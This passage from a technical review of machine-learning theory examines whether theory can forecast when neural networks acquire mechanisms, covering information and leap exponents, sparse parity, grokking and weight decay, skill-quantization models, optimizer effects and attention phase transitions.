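Ben Arous and colleagues proved these rates, up to logarithmic factors, for a version of gradient descent that resets the weight vector to unit length after every step. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) shows that plain gradient descent also needs roughly d^(k−1) steps when k is 2 or more. The table leaves out constants, so it can rank targets by how long they take to learn but can't predict the step at which each will be learned.

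Once m is well above zero, about d further steps are enough, whatever k is. For k = 3 and d = 1,000, this final stage is roughly a thousandth of the run. Before it, the loss barely falls even as m grows. When m has risen from 0.03 to 0.1, the loss for z³ − 3z has completed only 0.1% of its total fall. In experiments with d = 3,000, Ben Arous and colleagues used 300,000 examples for z² and 90 million for z³ − 3z. When they started the student at m = 0.5 instead, 1.5 million examples were enough for either target.

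Runs that started at m = 0.5 also followed nearly the same path, whereas runs from random weights did not. The initial sign of m matters too. With k = 3, about half of all seeds start with a negative m, which the gradient pushes towards zero, and the proof excludes them. So even in this simple model, the law gives the order of magnitude of the wait but not the exact step for a particular run.

The exponent also depends on the student. If the target is z² − 1 and the student's unit is linear, the average loss doesn't depend on m, so training never finds the direction.

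### Staircases and leaps

When a target has several hidden features, learning one can make the next easier to find. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compared two targets whose inputs are d random bits, each +1 or −1. The first is the product z₁z₂z₃z₄ of four bits in unknown positions. The second, which they call a staircase, is z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄. Both depend on the same four bits, but the product takes about d³ steps to learn (a billion when d is 1,000), while the staircase takes about d (a thousand).

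In the product, no set of three or fewer bits is correlated with the label, so the network has to align with all four at once. The initial signal on the relevant weights is of order d^(−3/2), or about 0.00003 for d = 1,000. In the staircase, z₁ alone is correlated with the label. Once the network has found z₁, the term z₁z₂ provides a strong signal about z₂, and the network learns the remaining bits in the same way.

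To generalize this, one writes the target as a sum of products and orders the products so that the hardest stage adds as few new bits as possible. The leap is the number of new bits at that stage. The staircase has leap 1 and the four-bit product has leap 4. For Gaussian inputs, the definition counts repeated factors, and with a single hidden direction the leap equals the information exponent. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that one-pass training takes about d steps for leap 1 and d^(leap−1) steps for larger leaps.

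They tested this with 100 input bits and 300 hidden units. The target was a sum of four products, of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits, each including all the bits of the one before. The network learned the four terms one after another, with plateaus in between, as expected for leaps of 4, 4 and 5. They proved the law only for two-layer networks trained one layer at a time, on some targets with Gaussian inputs. Their proof of learning in stages also requires each leap to be at least as large as the one before.

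If the rule holds more widely, when a mechanism emerges depends on what else the network is trained to compute. Learning a product of eight bits alone should take about d⁷ steps. If the target also contains the product of four of those bits, the number falls to about d³. With d = 1,000, that is a billion steps instead of 10²¹, which no one could run. A forecaster who studied only the eight-bit product would conclude that the network could never learn it.

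### Sparse parity and progress that the loss hides

The product of a few bits among many is called a sparse parity, because its sign shows whether the number of −1s among those bits is even or odd. There are 19,600 ways to choose 3 bits out of 50, and about 20 random examples contain enough information to identify the right 3. Gradient descent can't narrow down the choice that quickly, because a guess with two of the three bits right predicts the label no better than chance.

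Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained 15 kinds of network to compute the parity of 2 to 4 relevant bits in inputs of 10, 20 or 30 bits. For every combination of settings, there was at least one learning rate at which a fifth or more of the runs solved the task within 100,000 steps. The training time grew roughly as a power of the number of input bits, and the exponent increased with the number of relevant bits. In most cases the error stayed near chance for a long time and then dropped quickly.

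Barak and colleagues give several reasons to reject the idea that a flat loss followed by a sudden drop comes from the network searching at random until it happens on a solution. A random search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but none of a million runs did. Runs that started from the same weights but trained on different examples also succeeded at similar times, so the timing depended mainly on the initial weights.

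Their explanation is that the average gradient is larger on the relevant weights from the start, and training steadily amplifies the difference. For a parity of three bits among 50, Abbe and colleagues' estimates put the signal at about 1/50 on a relevant weight and 1/2,500 on any other. Barak and colleagues proved that, for an idealized network trained with very small steps, the error stays at 49% or more for almost all the time before convergence. They also found quantities that change steadily while the loss and error are flat.

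In two of the wider networks, whose units raise their input to a power, the error fell steadily from the beginning, without a plateau. A more serious problem for forecasting is that the power law stopped holding as the number of bits grew, and the time then increased faster than expected from small cases.

### Reusing examples changes the law

The d^(k−1) law assumes that each step uses a fresh example. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) shows that using each batch of examples twice avoids this limit for many targets. Reusing batches can even outperform one-pass training that sees more examples in total.

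The first gradient step on an example changes the weights by an amount that depends on its label. When the same example returns, the unit's response to it also depends on the label, so the second gradient involves a nonlinear function of the label, such as its cube. For y = z³ − 3z, the label has the same sign as z when z is beyond about ±1.73 and the opposite sign otherwise, and the two effects cancel on average. Cubing the label gives more weight to extreme values of z, so the effects no longer cancel. The cubed label has an information exponent of 1, which reduces the number of examples needed from order d² to order d, or from a million to a thousand when d = 1,000.

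Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, define the generative exponent as the lowest exponent that any such transformation can reach. According to *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), it is 2 for even polynomials and 1 for all other polynomials. The polynomials that looked hopeless for one-pass training are therefore among the easy cases. But Damian and colleagues constructed smooth targets with arbitrarily high generative exponents. When the exponent g is above 2, two broad classes of efficient algorithms need at least d^(g/2) examples, although a number of examples proportional to d contains enough information. *The Generative Leap* (2025) extends the idea to several hidden directions.

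Transforming the labels does not make parity easier to learn, because any function of a ±1 label is the same label rescaled and shifted. Barak and colleagues note that a different algorithm, which treats the examples as a system of linear equations, can find a noise-free parity quickly, though researchers believe that no fast method works if the labels are even slightly noisy. So when a mechanism emerges depends on the training algorithm as well as the task.

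Three papers from 2026 add further qualifications. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* finds that using the whole training set at every step requires fewer examples than one-pass SGD, even for a target with generative exponent 2, where transforming the labels would still leave a factor of log d in the number of examples. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* finds that strong noise makes a hidden direction hard to find efficiently even when the generative exponent is low, and that it delays specialization in committee machines for the same reason. *Interactive Learning of Single-Index Models via Stochastic Gradient Descent* shows that the information exponent no longer predicts how long learning takes when the learner's choices affect what it sees next, so that the inputs are not independent draws from one distribution.

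### What a forecaster would have to know

To use these laws, a researcher has to know the distribution of the inputs, how the target breaks down into simpler parts, the student's activation function, the learning rate, and whether training reuses examples. In a teacher–student experiment, the researcher chooses all of these. For a language model, the engineers know the training procedure, but nobody can write down the target as a sum of products, and much of interpretability research is an attempt to find the hidden features.

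One could instead estimate the exponent by measuring how long a mechanism takes to emerge in small networks and extrapolating. Suppose a feature takes 5 million steps to appear at d = 1,000. At d = 10,000, it will take 500 million steps if the time grows as d², or 5 billion if it grows as d³. Measurements at several sizes could distinguish these laws, but extrapolation works only if the same law holds at larger sizes, and in Barak and colleagues' parity experiments it did not. In a real model, d could also stand for the width of the vectors, the vocabulary size or the context length, and the waiting time may grow differently with each.

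## Can theory date the delayed generalization known as grokking?

Training repeatedly on the same examples can produce another kind of delay, in which a network fits them all early but learns the rule behind them much later. Power and colleagues (2022) first reported this in small transformers trained on arithmetic and named it grokking. The standard task is addition modulo a prime number p, which works like adding hours on a clock with p hours. For p = 97 there are 9,409 possible sums, and the network might train on half of them. It typically gets all of these right within a few hundred steps but still fails on the rest. Thousands of steps later, its accuracy on the unseen sums rises steeply to nearly 100%. The task is well suited to testing theory because repeating a run takes little compute and researchers already know which circuit replaces the memorized answers.

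### How the network adds

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer performs modular addition. The network places each number on a circle, so adding two numbers becomes adding two angles.

1. The first layer converts the inputs a and b into the sines and cosines of the angles wa and wb. Here w = 2πk/p, and k is a whole number called the frequency.
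2. The middle of the network multiplies these values and combines them, using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).
3. The last layer gives every possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

A single frequency barely separates the correct answer from its neighbors. With p = 97 and k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbors score 0.998. Adding the scores from a second frequency, k = 30, widens the gap to the best wrong answer from 0.002 to 0.12. Trained networks use several frequencies. This mechanism is called a Fourier circuit, after the mathematics of splitting signals into frequencies.

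Nanda and colleagues found that the circuit forms gradually while test accuracy is still poor. They divided training into memorization, circuit formation and a cleanup phase, in which weight decay removes the memorized answers. They tracked the circuit with several progress measures, including the loss when only the circuit's frequencies are kept in the network's output. This loss falls smoothly before test accuracy jumps. But they took those frequencies from the trained network, so they could compute the measure only after training.

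### Competing states in a two-layer network

In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) asked when the generalizing state becomes favored. They train a student network with weight decay and random noise in every step until its statistics settle. The teacher's label depends on one direction of the input, through a linear term and a smaller cubic term. The order parameter m is the overlap between a hidden unit's weights and that direction, and its probability is proportional to exp(−d s(m)), as in the first section's examples. At first, s(m) is lowest at m = 0, where the unit has not learned the teacher's direction. It also has two higher minima near m = ±1, where the unit's weights are aligned with that direction.

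The control quantity is

u = n²σ_a² / (σ⁴dN)

where n is the number of examples, N the number of hidden units, σ² the noise level and σ_a² the scale of the output weights. More data raises u, while more noise or a wider network lowers it. For the teacher they tested, the theory puts the transition at u ≈ 30.2. With 150 inputs, 3,000 examples and 700 hidden units, this corresponds to a noise level of 0.18.

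The hidden units do not all switch together, because when some of them align, the network's error falls, which weakens the pull on the rest. Over a range of u, the valleys therefore stay equally deep while a growing share of units moves into the outer ones. Rubin and colleagues compare this to droplets condensing from vapor.

They checked the theory on ensembles of 200 networks at several sizes. As the networks grew, the distribution of overlaps approached the calculated one, and the students began to learn the cubic term at a noise level of about 0.18. This threshold was calculated without fitting it to the trained networks. The experiment tested noise levels 0.05 apart, so it could locate the transition only roughly. The students also learned the cubic term from 3,000 examples, whereas the theory of infinitely wide networks predicts that about 500,000 would be needed.

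The evidence for modular addition is weaker. Shifting both inputs of the addition table only shifts the answer, and Rubin and colleagues use this symmetry to treat each frequency separately. In their numerical solution for modulus p = 401, the transition starts at a noise level of 0.227, and the error has fallen by 30% at 0.175. They trained no networks on this task and compared the result only with earlier experiments by Gromov (2023). They added an artificial form of weight decay to make the equations solvable. They also assumed that the network trains on the whole addition table, so there are no unseen sums to generalize to.

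In a separate experiment, Rubin and colleagues trained 50 networks at each of three widths on only 600 examples, for 7 million passes through the data. The networks with 700 units showed a late, sharp drop in test loss. The theory explains why narrow networks learn the cubic term and wide ones do not, but it does not predict the training step at which the drop occurs.

### Waiting for weights to shrink

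Simpler models do predict when grokking happens. In a linear model with more weights than training examples, the examples constrain only some combinations of the weights, and gradient descent fits those quickly. The other combinations start at random values that don't affect predictions on the training examples but cause errors on new inputs. Only weight decay shrinks these values, multiplying them by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay strength. The squared error they cause therefore falls as e^(−2ηλt), where t is the number of steps. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, a hundredfold reduction takes about 23,000 steps, and halving λ doubles that number.

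Xu, Vardi and Safran proved in *To Grok Grokking* (2026) that delayed generalization occurs in a linear model. They also found that training settings affect the delay in qualitatively the same way in nonlinear networks. In *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (2023), Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai calculated exact grokking times for linear networks with Gaussian inputs. They showed that the sudden rise in accuracy can be an artifact of a cutoff in the scoring, as with some emergent abilities. These linear models contain nothing like a Fourier circuit, so a long delay followed by a steep rise in test accuracy is not enough to show that a mechanism has formed.

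Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, apply similar reasoning to modular arithmetic. Memorizing takes large weights and the Fourier circuit takes smaller ones, so the network has to wait for weight decay to close the gap. If V is the sum of the squared weights, the delay is, up to a constant factor,

(1/ηλ) × log(V after memorizing / V after generalizing)

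The ratio ranged from 7.5 to 28.5 in their experiments, so for η = 0.001 and λ = 1 the formula gives a delay of about 2,000 to 3,400 steps. Across 293 runs, the delay was roughly inversely proportional to both the weight decay and the learning rate, as the formula implies. The proof treats the network as nearly linear close to a solution. The condition that would guarantee this requires a width far above 2,000, but their networks had a width of 128. They argue that the exponential shrinkage they measured justifies the approximation anyway.

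Truong and colleagues also used the law to forecast when a network would generalize, making each forecast as soon as the network had memorized its training set. The average error over 60 seeds was 34.6%. This is the closest that work on grokking has come to predicting when generalization will occur. But the law depends on the size of the weights after generalization, which a forecaster would have to derive or take from earlier runs.

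*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026), by most of the same group, tested whether the size of the weights controls the timing. Ordinary training runs generalized when the norm, the square root of V, reached a value that varied by only 1–2% as the share of sums used for training went from 30% to 65%. When the team instead held the norm constant throughout training, the networks generalized at whatever value the team chose, so generalization doesn't require a particular norm. But the time needed grew exponentially with the norm, and by the team's fitted formula a norm 10% higher roughly doubles the wait.

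The fitted rate was about twice as large for a network with attention. Layer normalization, which rescales the vectors inside most transformers, altered the effect. Truong and colleagues cite work by Golechha, who observed grokking without weight decay while the weight norm was increasing, and a formula based on shrinking weights can't predict when grokking occurs in those cases.

### Boundaries and success rates

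*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026) reports on 210 small transformers trained on addition modulo 97 with 13 strengths of weight decay (λ). Almost none generalized at low values, and nearly all did from about 0.1 to 2. Verma fitted a curve to the success rates and estimated the boundary between these regimes at λ = 0.0158, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.0109 to 0.0200. Above the boundary, the time to generalize fell roughly as (λ − 0.0158)^(−0.757). Both the boundary and the exponent were estimated from these runs, so neither is a prediction. Between λ = 0.1 and λ = 2, the time fell from 1,090 to 83 epochs (passes through the training set), a factor of 13. A delay inversely proportional to weight decay would have fallen by a factor of 20, though the measured times also include the time to memorize.

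The boundary may partly reflect when Verma stopped training. If weights shrink at a rate proportional to λ, a run with too little weight decay has not had time to finish. Verma's calculation from this assumption gives a boundary of 0.0124 for 20,000 epochs, inside the measured interval. But it uses a constant fitted to one training run. When Verma refitted the constant for five seeds, only three gave a boundary inside the interval. The same formula would put the boundary for 10,000 epochs at about 0.025. Verma measured 0.0077 in separate runs of that length, though these used a mixture of four arithmetic operations, which complicates the comparison. The formula has not been shown to predict the boundary in new runs. The boundary also depends on the architecture, and was 0.051 for a network without attention.

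Verma did set one standard before seeing the outcome. Two statistical models used measurements from epoch 1,000 to predict whether a run would keep its ability to generalize. Verma would call the measurements predictive only if a model ranked a successful run above an unsuccessful one at least 85% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On 50 new runs, the better model did so about 80% of the time.

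Success near such a boundary is partly a matter of chance. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a small transformer (11,856 parameters) on modular arithmetic and counted a run as a success if it reached 70% accuracy on unseen inputs. For addition modulo 10, the success rate was 20% without weight decay, 27% with a weight decay of 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and 0% at 1.0. Ootani expected this rise and fall from earlier work. On a harder task with four inputs, success also depended on the amount of data. None of five runs succeeded with 10% of the possible inputs, three did with 20%, and all five did with 40%.

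Ootani found that the same seed could produce a different result when the number of processor threads changed, which affects only the order in which the computer adds rounded numbers. The outcome changed for 49 of 300 seeds, but the total number of successes changed only from 74 to 81. As in Zhao and colleagues' addition experiments, a forecast can give a success rate but not whether a single run will succeed. The timing also varied, from about epoch 320 to 760 in ten successful runs at a weight decay of 0.1. However, Ootani's networks are an imperfect example of grokking because they memorize only shortly before they generalize.

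### A signal that comes early but does not give the date

Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, looked for signs of the circuit during the delay by training two-layer transformers on nine tasks, with 20 seeds each. Sivasankar found the frequency (or its equivalent in tasks other than modular arithmetic) to which each hidden unit responded most strongly, then measured how many units had the same one. In multiplication modulo 59, 97 and 113, this measure passed a preset threshold an average of 1,960, 1,237 and 405 steps before the network generalized.

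Units began to agree early, but when they did so only weakly predicted when a run would generalize. The rank correlation between the two times was 0.18, where 1 would mean that the runs reached both points in the same order. All 179 runs that generalized had memorized their training set first, and in every task memorization came earlier on average than the agreement between units. The first version of the paper had described this agreement as a cause of grokking and the earliest available predictor of the circuit. Sivasankar withdrew both claims after finding that the significance test was invalid and that the experiment meant to test causation had changed the weight decay rather than the agreement.

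Forecasts also need a baseline, such as the average of a few earlier runs. For multiplication modulo 113, every run generalized between steps 2,500 and 3,300, so a guess of 2,900 would have been wrong by at most 16%. In *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026), by contrast, five runs of a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 took 5,538 ± 2,977 epochs to generalize. An average error of 35% would be good in the second setting but worse than the baseline in the first.

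### Knowing the circuit in advance

Sivasankar's multiplication experiment shows how much the measurement depends on knowing the circuit, which determines how the answers should be ordered. Listing the nonzero numbers modulo a prime as successive powers of a suitable number turns multiplication into addition of their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. For p = 97, Sivasankar analyzed the same activations with the answers ordered by exponent and in ordinary numerical order. The signal came before generalization in 17 of 20 runs with the exponent order, but in only one with the numerical order.

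Even for modular arithmetic, the textbook circuit does not describe every trained network. In *Grokking*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) saw the number embeddings of a 48-layer transformer form a ring as it learned subtraction modulo 97. Ootani found no such ring in the tiny network, although its outputs were periodic when it generalized. Zhong and colleagues (2023) had already shown that different runs can learn different algorithms for the same task.

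*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that the fact that a Fourier circuit can do modular addition does not explain why training finds that circuit, and it criticizes an earlier analysis for assuming the Fourier form. Rubin and colleagues could derive the relevant frequencies from the symmetry of the addition table. But a theorist studying a capability whose circuit nobody has identified would first have to work out which order parameter to calculate.

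## If each skill is learned abruptly, what sets the order and the date?

Experiments on grokking usually give a network a single task. A language model learns many things from the same text, and its overall loss falls smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that this smooth curve is the sum of many small, sudden drops. They suppose that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, called quanta, each of which the network either has or lacks. Each skill helps with only some examples, and the network learns the most frequently used skills first.

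### Many drops under a smooth curve

Suppose the k-th most common skill has a frequency proportional to k^−(1+γ), where γ > 0. Once the network has learned the first n skills, the remaining loss comes from examples that need the others. Adding up their frequencies gives a loss proportional to n^−γ. If the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, the loss after T steps is proportional to T^(−γ/(1+γ)). With γ = 0.4, the tenth skill takes 25 times as long to learn as the first, and the hundredth takes about 630 times as long, while each tenfold increase in training time roughly halves the remaining loss.

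Michaud and colleagues tested this on multitask sparse parity. The input starts with 500 control bits, of which exactly one is on, followed by 100 random bits. The control bit that is on determines which three random bits the network has to compute the parity of, so each control bit corresponds to one skill. The loss on each skill stayed flat and then dropped, generally earlier for more common skills, while the average loss fell as a power law. In a similar experiment with 64 skills, *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) found that the drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the drop for a typical skill.

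### A date for each skill

In the quantization model, the link between frequency and learning time is an assumption. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derived it from a simplified network for the same task. The parity functions are built into this model, so it only has to learn how strongly to use each one. The strength r of a skill is the product of two weights, in imitation of a network with two layers, and grows from almost 0 to 1. The gradient on each weight is proportional to the other weight, so growth speeds up as r increases and slows down as the error disappears. If the two weights start out equal, then

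dr/dt = 2ηp r(1 − r)

where η is the learning rate and p is the skill's frequency. The frequency appears because only a fraction p of the examples contributes to the skill's gradient. The solution is an S-shaped curve that starts at r₀:

r(t) = 1 / (1 + (1/r₀ − 1) e^(−2ηpt))

The skill is half learned at t = ln(1/r₀ − 1) / (2ηp), when the exponential term cancels the factor in front of it. If all skills start at the same r₀, only p differs between them, so this time is inversely proportional to the skill's frequency.

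The table shows three skills with relative frequencies of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. All start at r₀ = 0.001, and the learning rate is set so that 2ηp = 0.01 for the most common skill.

| Relative frequency | Step at which r = 0.1 | Step at which r = 0.5 | Step at which r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 471 | 691 | 910 |
| 0.1 | 4,710 | 6,907 | 9,104 |
| 0.01 | 47,100 | 69,100 | 91,000 |

The rarest skill takes about 44,000 steps to go from 10% to 90%, which is not sudden in absolute terms. On a logarithmic time axis, however, the three curves have the same shape and differ only by a shift. The starting value r₀ affects the timing much less than the frequency does. Making r₀ ten times smaller delays every skill by only a third.

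### Predicting later skills from the first

A real network has to find which bits matter, so it learns more slowly than a model with the parities built in. Nam and colleagues measured this delay on a two-layer network learning a single skill, and had to divide the model's growth rate by 22 to account for it. They then used the same factor for a network learning five skills. Each skill was a parity of 3 bits out of 32, and the kth skill's frequency was proportional to k^−1.6. The predicted curves began to rise at about the same times as the measured ones, even though the model predicts that the fifth skill takes 13 times as long as the first. The network took longer than predicted to finish learning each skill, because several hidden units contribute to a skill and some of them learn slowly.

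The team did the same for the amount of data and the size of the network, fitting one constant in each case. A network learning a single skill needed about 800 examples of it. On that basis, the five-skill network should learn its most common skill from a training set of about 1,350 examples and its rarest from about 17,700. These predictions roughly matched the measurements, but the real transitions were more abrupt than predicted. Nam and colleagues suspect that a network treats a few examples of a rare skill as noise. For size, the constant was four hidden units per skill. The results varied much more between runs, and some small networks used their units for a rare skill and left out a more common one.

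This forecast is useful because measuring the first skill gives approximate dates for four others. But the researchers set the frequencies themselves, and the later skills were exactly as hard as the first. A parity of four bits would need its own constant. They also trained a transformer on five such skills and found that the step at which each reached 5% of its full strength followed the predicted power of k. This supports the link between frequency and date in a second architecture.

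### Features that share a network

Nam and colleagues' model also assumes that learning one skill doesn't affect the others. In a real network the skills share hidden units, so they could interfere. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, proved that the interference is negligible in one such case. Their teacher has many hidden units, each of which responds to a different direction of the input, and the student has two layers and sees each example once. Every example involves all the features, so none is rarer than another, and a feature's output weight a takes the place of frequency. At a fixed learning rate, a feature's date is proportional to

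1 / (a m₀^(k−2))

where m₀ is the initial overlap between the feature and the student unit that will learn it, and k is the information exponent, here an even number above 2. Shortly before this date the overlap is still close to zero, and shortly after it is close to one.

The student's units start with such small weights that they barely affect one another. Once a unit has matched a feature, that feature no longer contributes to the error, so it stops attracting other units. Under the formula, the order also depends on chance. For k = 4, doubling the initial overlap means the feature is learned in a quarter of the time. A feature with a third of another's output weight can therefore be learned first if some student unit happens to start with twice as much overlap with it.

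The learning rate also affects how far apart in time the features are learned. If the output weights fall as 1, 2^−0.8, 3^−0.8 and so on, the tenth feature takes about 6 times as long to learn as the first in the same run. But weaker features also need a smaller learning rate. If each feature is trained in a separate run, at the largest learning rate the proof allows for it, the tenth takes about 40 times as long as the first. The proof requires the number of features to be at most a small power of the number of inputs. In simulations well outside that condition, with 1,024 features and 2,048 inputs, the loss still fell at roughly the predicted rate.

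### When separate facts join up

When a network learns a skill can also depend on how many different facts it has seen, not only on frequency. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) studied such a skill in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*. They trained small transformers on an artificial language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided into 10 classes. An entity can have only properties from its own class, so a telephone, for example, can't walk. Each entity appears with only some of its class's properties, and the network has to infer that the others are valid too.

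The networks learned the grammar first, within a few hundred training steps. At around 1,000 steps, they suddenly learned which verbs can go with which subjects and objects. Their accuracy on descriptive properties stayed just above 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes, until about 10,000 steps. It then climbed to 30–35%, higher than the 20% they could have reached at most by memorizing the pairs seen in training.

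To explain the last change, Lubana and colleagues treat entities and properties as points in a graph and draw a link whenever a sentence pairs two of them. With few links, the clusters are small and separate. Once the number of links reaches about the square root of (entities × properties), a large cluster forms that connects a sizable share of all points. This is a percolation transition, which is second-order. If the network can infer that points in the same cluster belong together, it can start to generalize at this threshold. For 900 entities and 18,000 properties, the threshold is about 4,000 links out of 16 million possible pairs.

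Since links accumulate with training, the date should grow as the square root of the number of properties, so quadrupling the properties should double the date. Experimental results averaged over three seeds matched this for the descriptive properties, and the date for verbs did not change, as expected. Like Muşat and colleagues' square law, this predicts only how much the date shifts, so someone has to measure one date first.

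The theory did much worse on a related skill, putting scrambled sentences about descriptive properties back in order. The time the network took to learn this skill grew as the 1.5th power of the number of properties, so four times as many properties took eight times as long. With 1,800 entities instead of 900, the exponent was close to 2. Lubana and colleagues can't explain either exponent, though they suspect that the skill interacts with other mechanisms the network is learning. The percolation model could therefore predict when the network would acquire the underlying knowledge, but not when it would learn a task that uses it.

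### The optimizer can change the clock

The inverse relation between frequency and date also depends on the optimizer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trained a network on two parity tasks, one of them ten times rarer. Under the inverse relation, the rarer task should have taken ten times as long to learn, but with Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, it took only about twice as long. It began to improve rapidly just as the network finished learning the common one, a pattern they call the domino effect.

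Sign gradient descent, an extreme relative of Adam, shows why. It uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. As long as the common skill has the larger gradient, it determines nearly all the signs, and the rare skill makes little progress. Once the network has learned the common skill, that skill's gradient vanishes, and the rare skill then gets steps just as large. Plain gradient descent adds the two gradients, so both skills progress from the start at speeds proportional to their frequencies, and Adam's behavior falls between these two methods.

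Liu and colleagues describe this competition with one equation. If u is the part of a skill that the network has not yet learned, then

du_i/dt = −η p_i u_i / (N₀ + Σ p_j u_j)

where the sum runs over all skills and N₀ represents updates wasted on noise. When N₀ is large, the denominator is nearly constant, and each date is inversely proportional to frequency. When N₀ is zero, the skills divide a fixed rate of progress among themselves. The table uses the exact solution of this equation to compare the times at which three skills are 99% learned.

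| Relative frequency | Date relative to the first skill, N₀ very large | Date relative to the first skill, N₀ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 2.1 |

The skills appear in the same order in both columns, but using the wrong column would misdate the rarest skill by a factor of almost 50. N₀ in the equation is a fitted constant that depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the optimizer's settings.

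### When one skill needs another

Liu and colleagues also tested skills that build on each other. They trained a network equally often on the parity of two bits, the parity of two other bits, and the parity of all four. The network began to improve on the four-bit parity right after it had mastered the two smaller ones. When they replaced the four-bit parity with the parity of four unrelated bits, the network learned it much later, even though the frequency and number of bits were the same.

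A prerequisite can determine whether a network learns a skill at all. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained networks on four separate parities of 4 bits each and a composite parity of all 16 bits. With all five tasks in equal proportion, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite within 2 billion examples, and most of those needed no more than 200 million. When trained only on the composite, none of 40 learned it, although under the frequency rule they should have learned it sooner because it was five times as common. The effect resembles Abbe and colleagues' staircases, in which simpler terms of a target make the harder ones learnable. Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and do not claim that real tasks show effects this strong.

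In Minniti and colleagues' formula, the time to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty, given what the network already knows, divided by its frequency. When all skills were equally difficult, frequency predicted the order fairly well, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between a skill's frequency and the date it was learned. They then trained networks on pairs of skills in which one, the child, was defined in terms of the other, the parent. The networks learned the parents first when the child appeared 1.1 times as often as the parent, but learned most of the children first when the child appeared 5 times as often, apparently by a direct route that skipped the parent. So even a known dependency does not determine the order, and the formula gives a date only if someone can measure the difficulty before the skill appears.

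For language models, researchers know neither the list of skills nor their frequencies. Michaud and colleagues examined the loss on individual tokens in Pythia, a family of public language models of different sizes. For some tokens the loss dropped at one particular size, as it would if the prediction depended on a single skill. For most tokens it dropped at several sizes, which suggests that several skills contribute. They also looked for candidate skills by grouping tokens with similar gradients. The frequencies of these groups roughly followed the power law implied by the overall loss curve, but Michaud and colleagues call this result tentative.

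*What do Language Models Learn and When?* directly tests whether models learn simple tasks before the composite tasks built from them. It chains simple tasks together, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then capitalizing it. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite emerged no earlier than its parts. In 19 it emerged before one of them, and in 3 before both. Checkpoints were saved about 20 billion tokens apart, so skills that emerged close together could count as simultaneous. Even counting such ties as correct, predicting the order from the list of parts would have been wrong in 29% of cases.

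## How much data does attention need before its mechanism changes?

A network can often do the same task in more than one way, so its mechanism can change without a visible change in its test score. Cui and colleagues trained a small transformer to read 15 letters and report, for each position, how often the letter there occurs in the whole sequence. They made two versions by freezing some of the weights at zero. In one, the attention pattern hardly depends on the letters, and a later layer does the counting. In the other, identical letters attend to each other. Both versions get nearly every answer right, and each kept its mechanism when the team unfroze the weights and continued training. An equilibrium calculation can determine which of two such mechanisms fits a training set better, and at what amount of data the other starts to fit better.

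### From position to meaning

Cui and colleagues made this calculation for a single attention layer applied to two-token sentences. To mark the tokens' positions, the layer adds a fixed vector p to the first and −p to the second. It then takes the overlap of each token with one trainable weight vector, which gives two numbers, h₁ and h₂. The attention score between two tokens is the product of their numbers, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights. An ordinary head computes its scores from two separate weight matrices, called queries and keys. In this model a single vector serves as both, so the query and key weights are tied and have the lowest possible rank.

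The teacher's attention pattern mixes a part that depends on meaning, with share 1 − ω, and a part that depends only on position, with share ω. The meaning part follows the same product rule, with a hidden weight vector and no position markers. In the main experiments, the position part assigns 60% of each token's attention to the token itself and 40% to the other token.

A student can imitate either part. If its weights align with p so that h₁ = 0.45 and h₂ = −0.45, each token scores 0.2 with itself and −0.2 with the other, which gives the 60–40 split. If its weights align with the teacher's hidden vector, attention varies from sentence to sentence. For example, when h₁ = 1, the first token puts 62% of its attention on itself if h₂ = 0.5 and 82% if h₂ = −0.5.

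Two order parameters distinguish these mechanisms: m, the overlap of the student's weights with p, and θ, their overlap with the teacher's hidden vector. The equations have a positional solution, with m above zero and θ = 0, and a semantic solution, with θ above zero and m = 0. The positional solution has the lower training loss below a threshold α_c, and the semantic solution has the lower loss above it. Because the two solutions are separate minima of the training loss, θ jumps at the threshold, which makes the transition first-order.

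The amount of data matters because the semantic part is harder to learn than the positional part. The position markers are the same in every sentence, but the hidden vector has d unknown components, and a student needs a number of sentences proportional to d to estimate it. The threshold α_c has no single value, even within this model. It rises with ω, because a more positional teacher gives a weaker semantic signal, and it also depends on the teacher's positional pattern.

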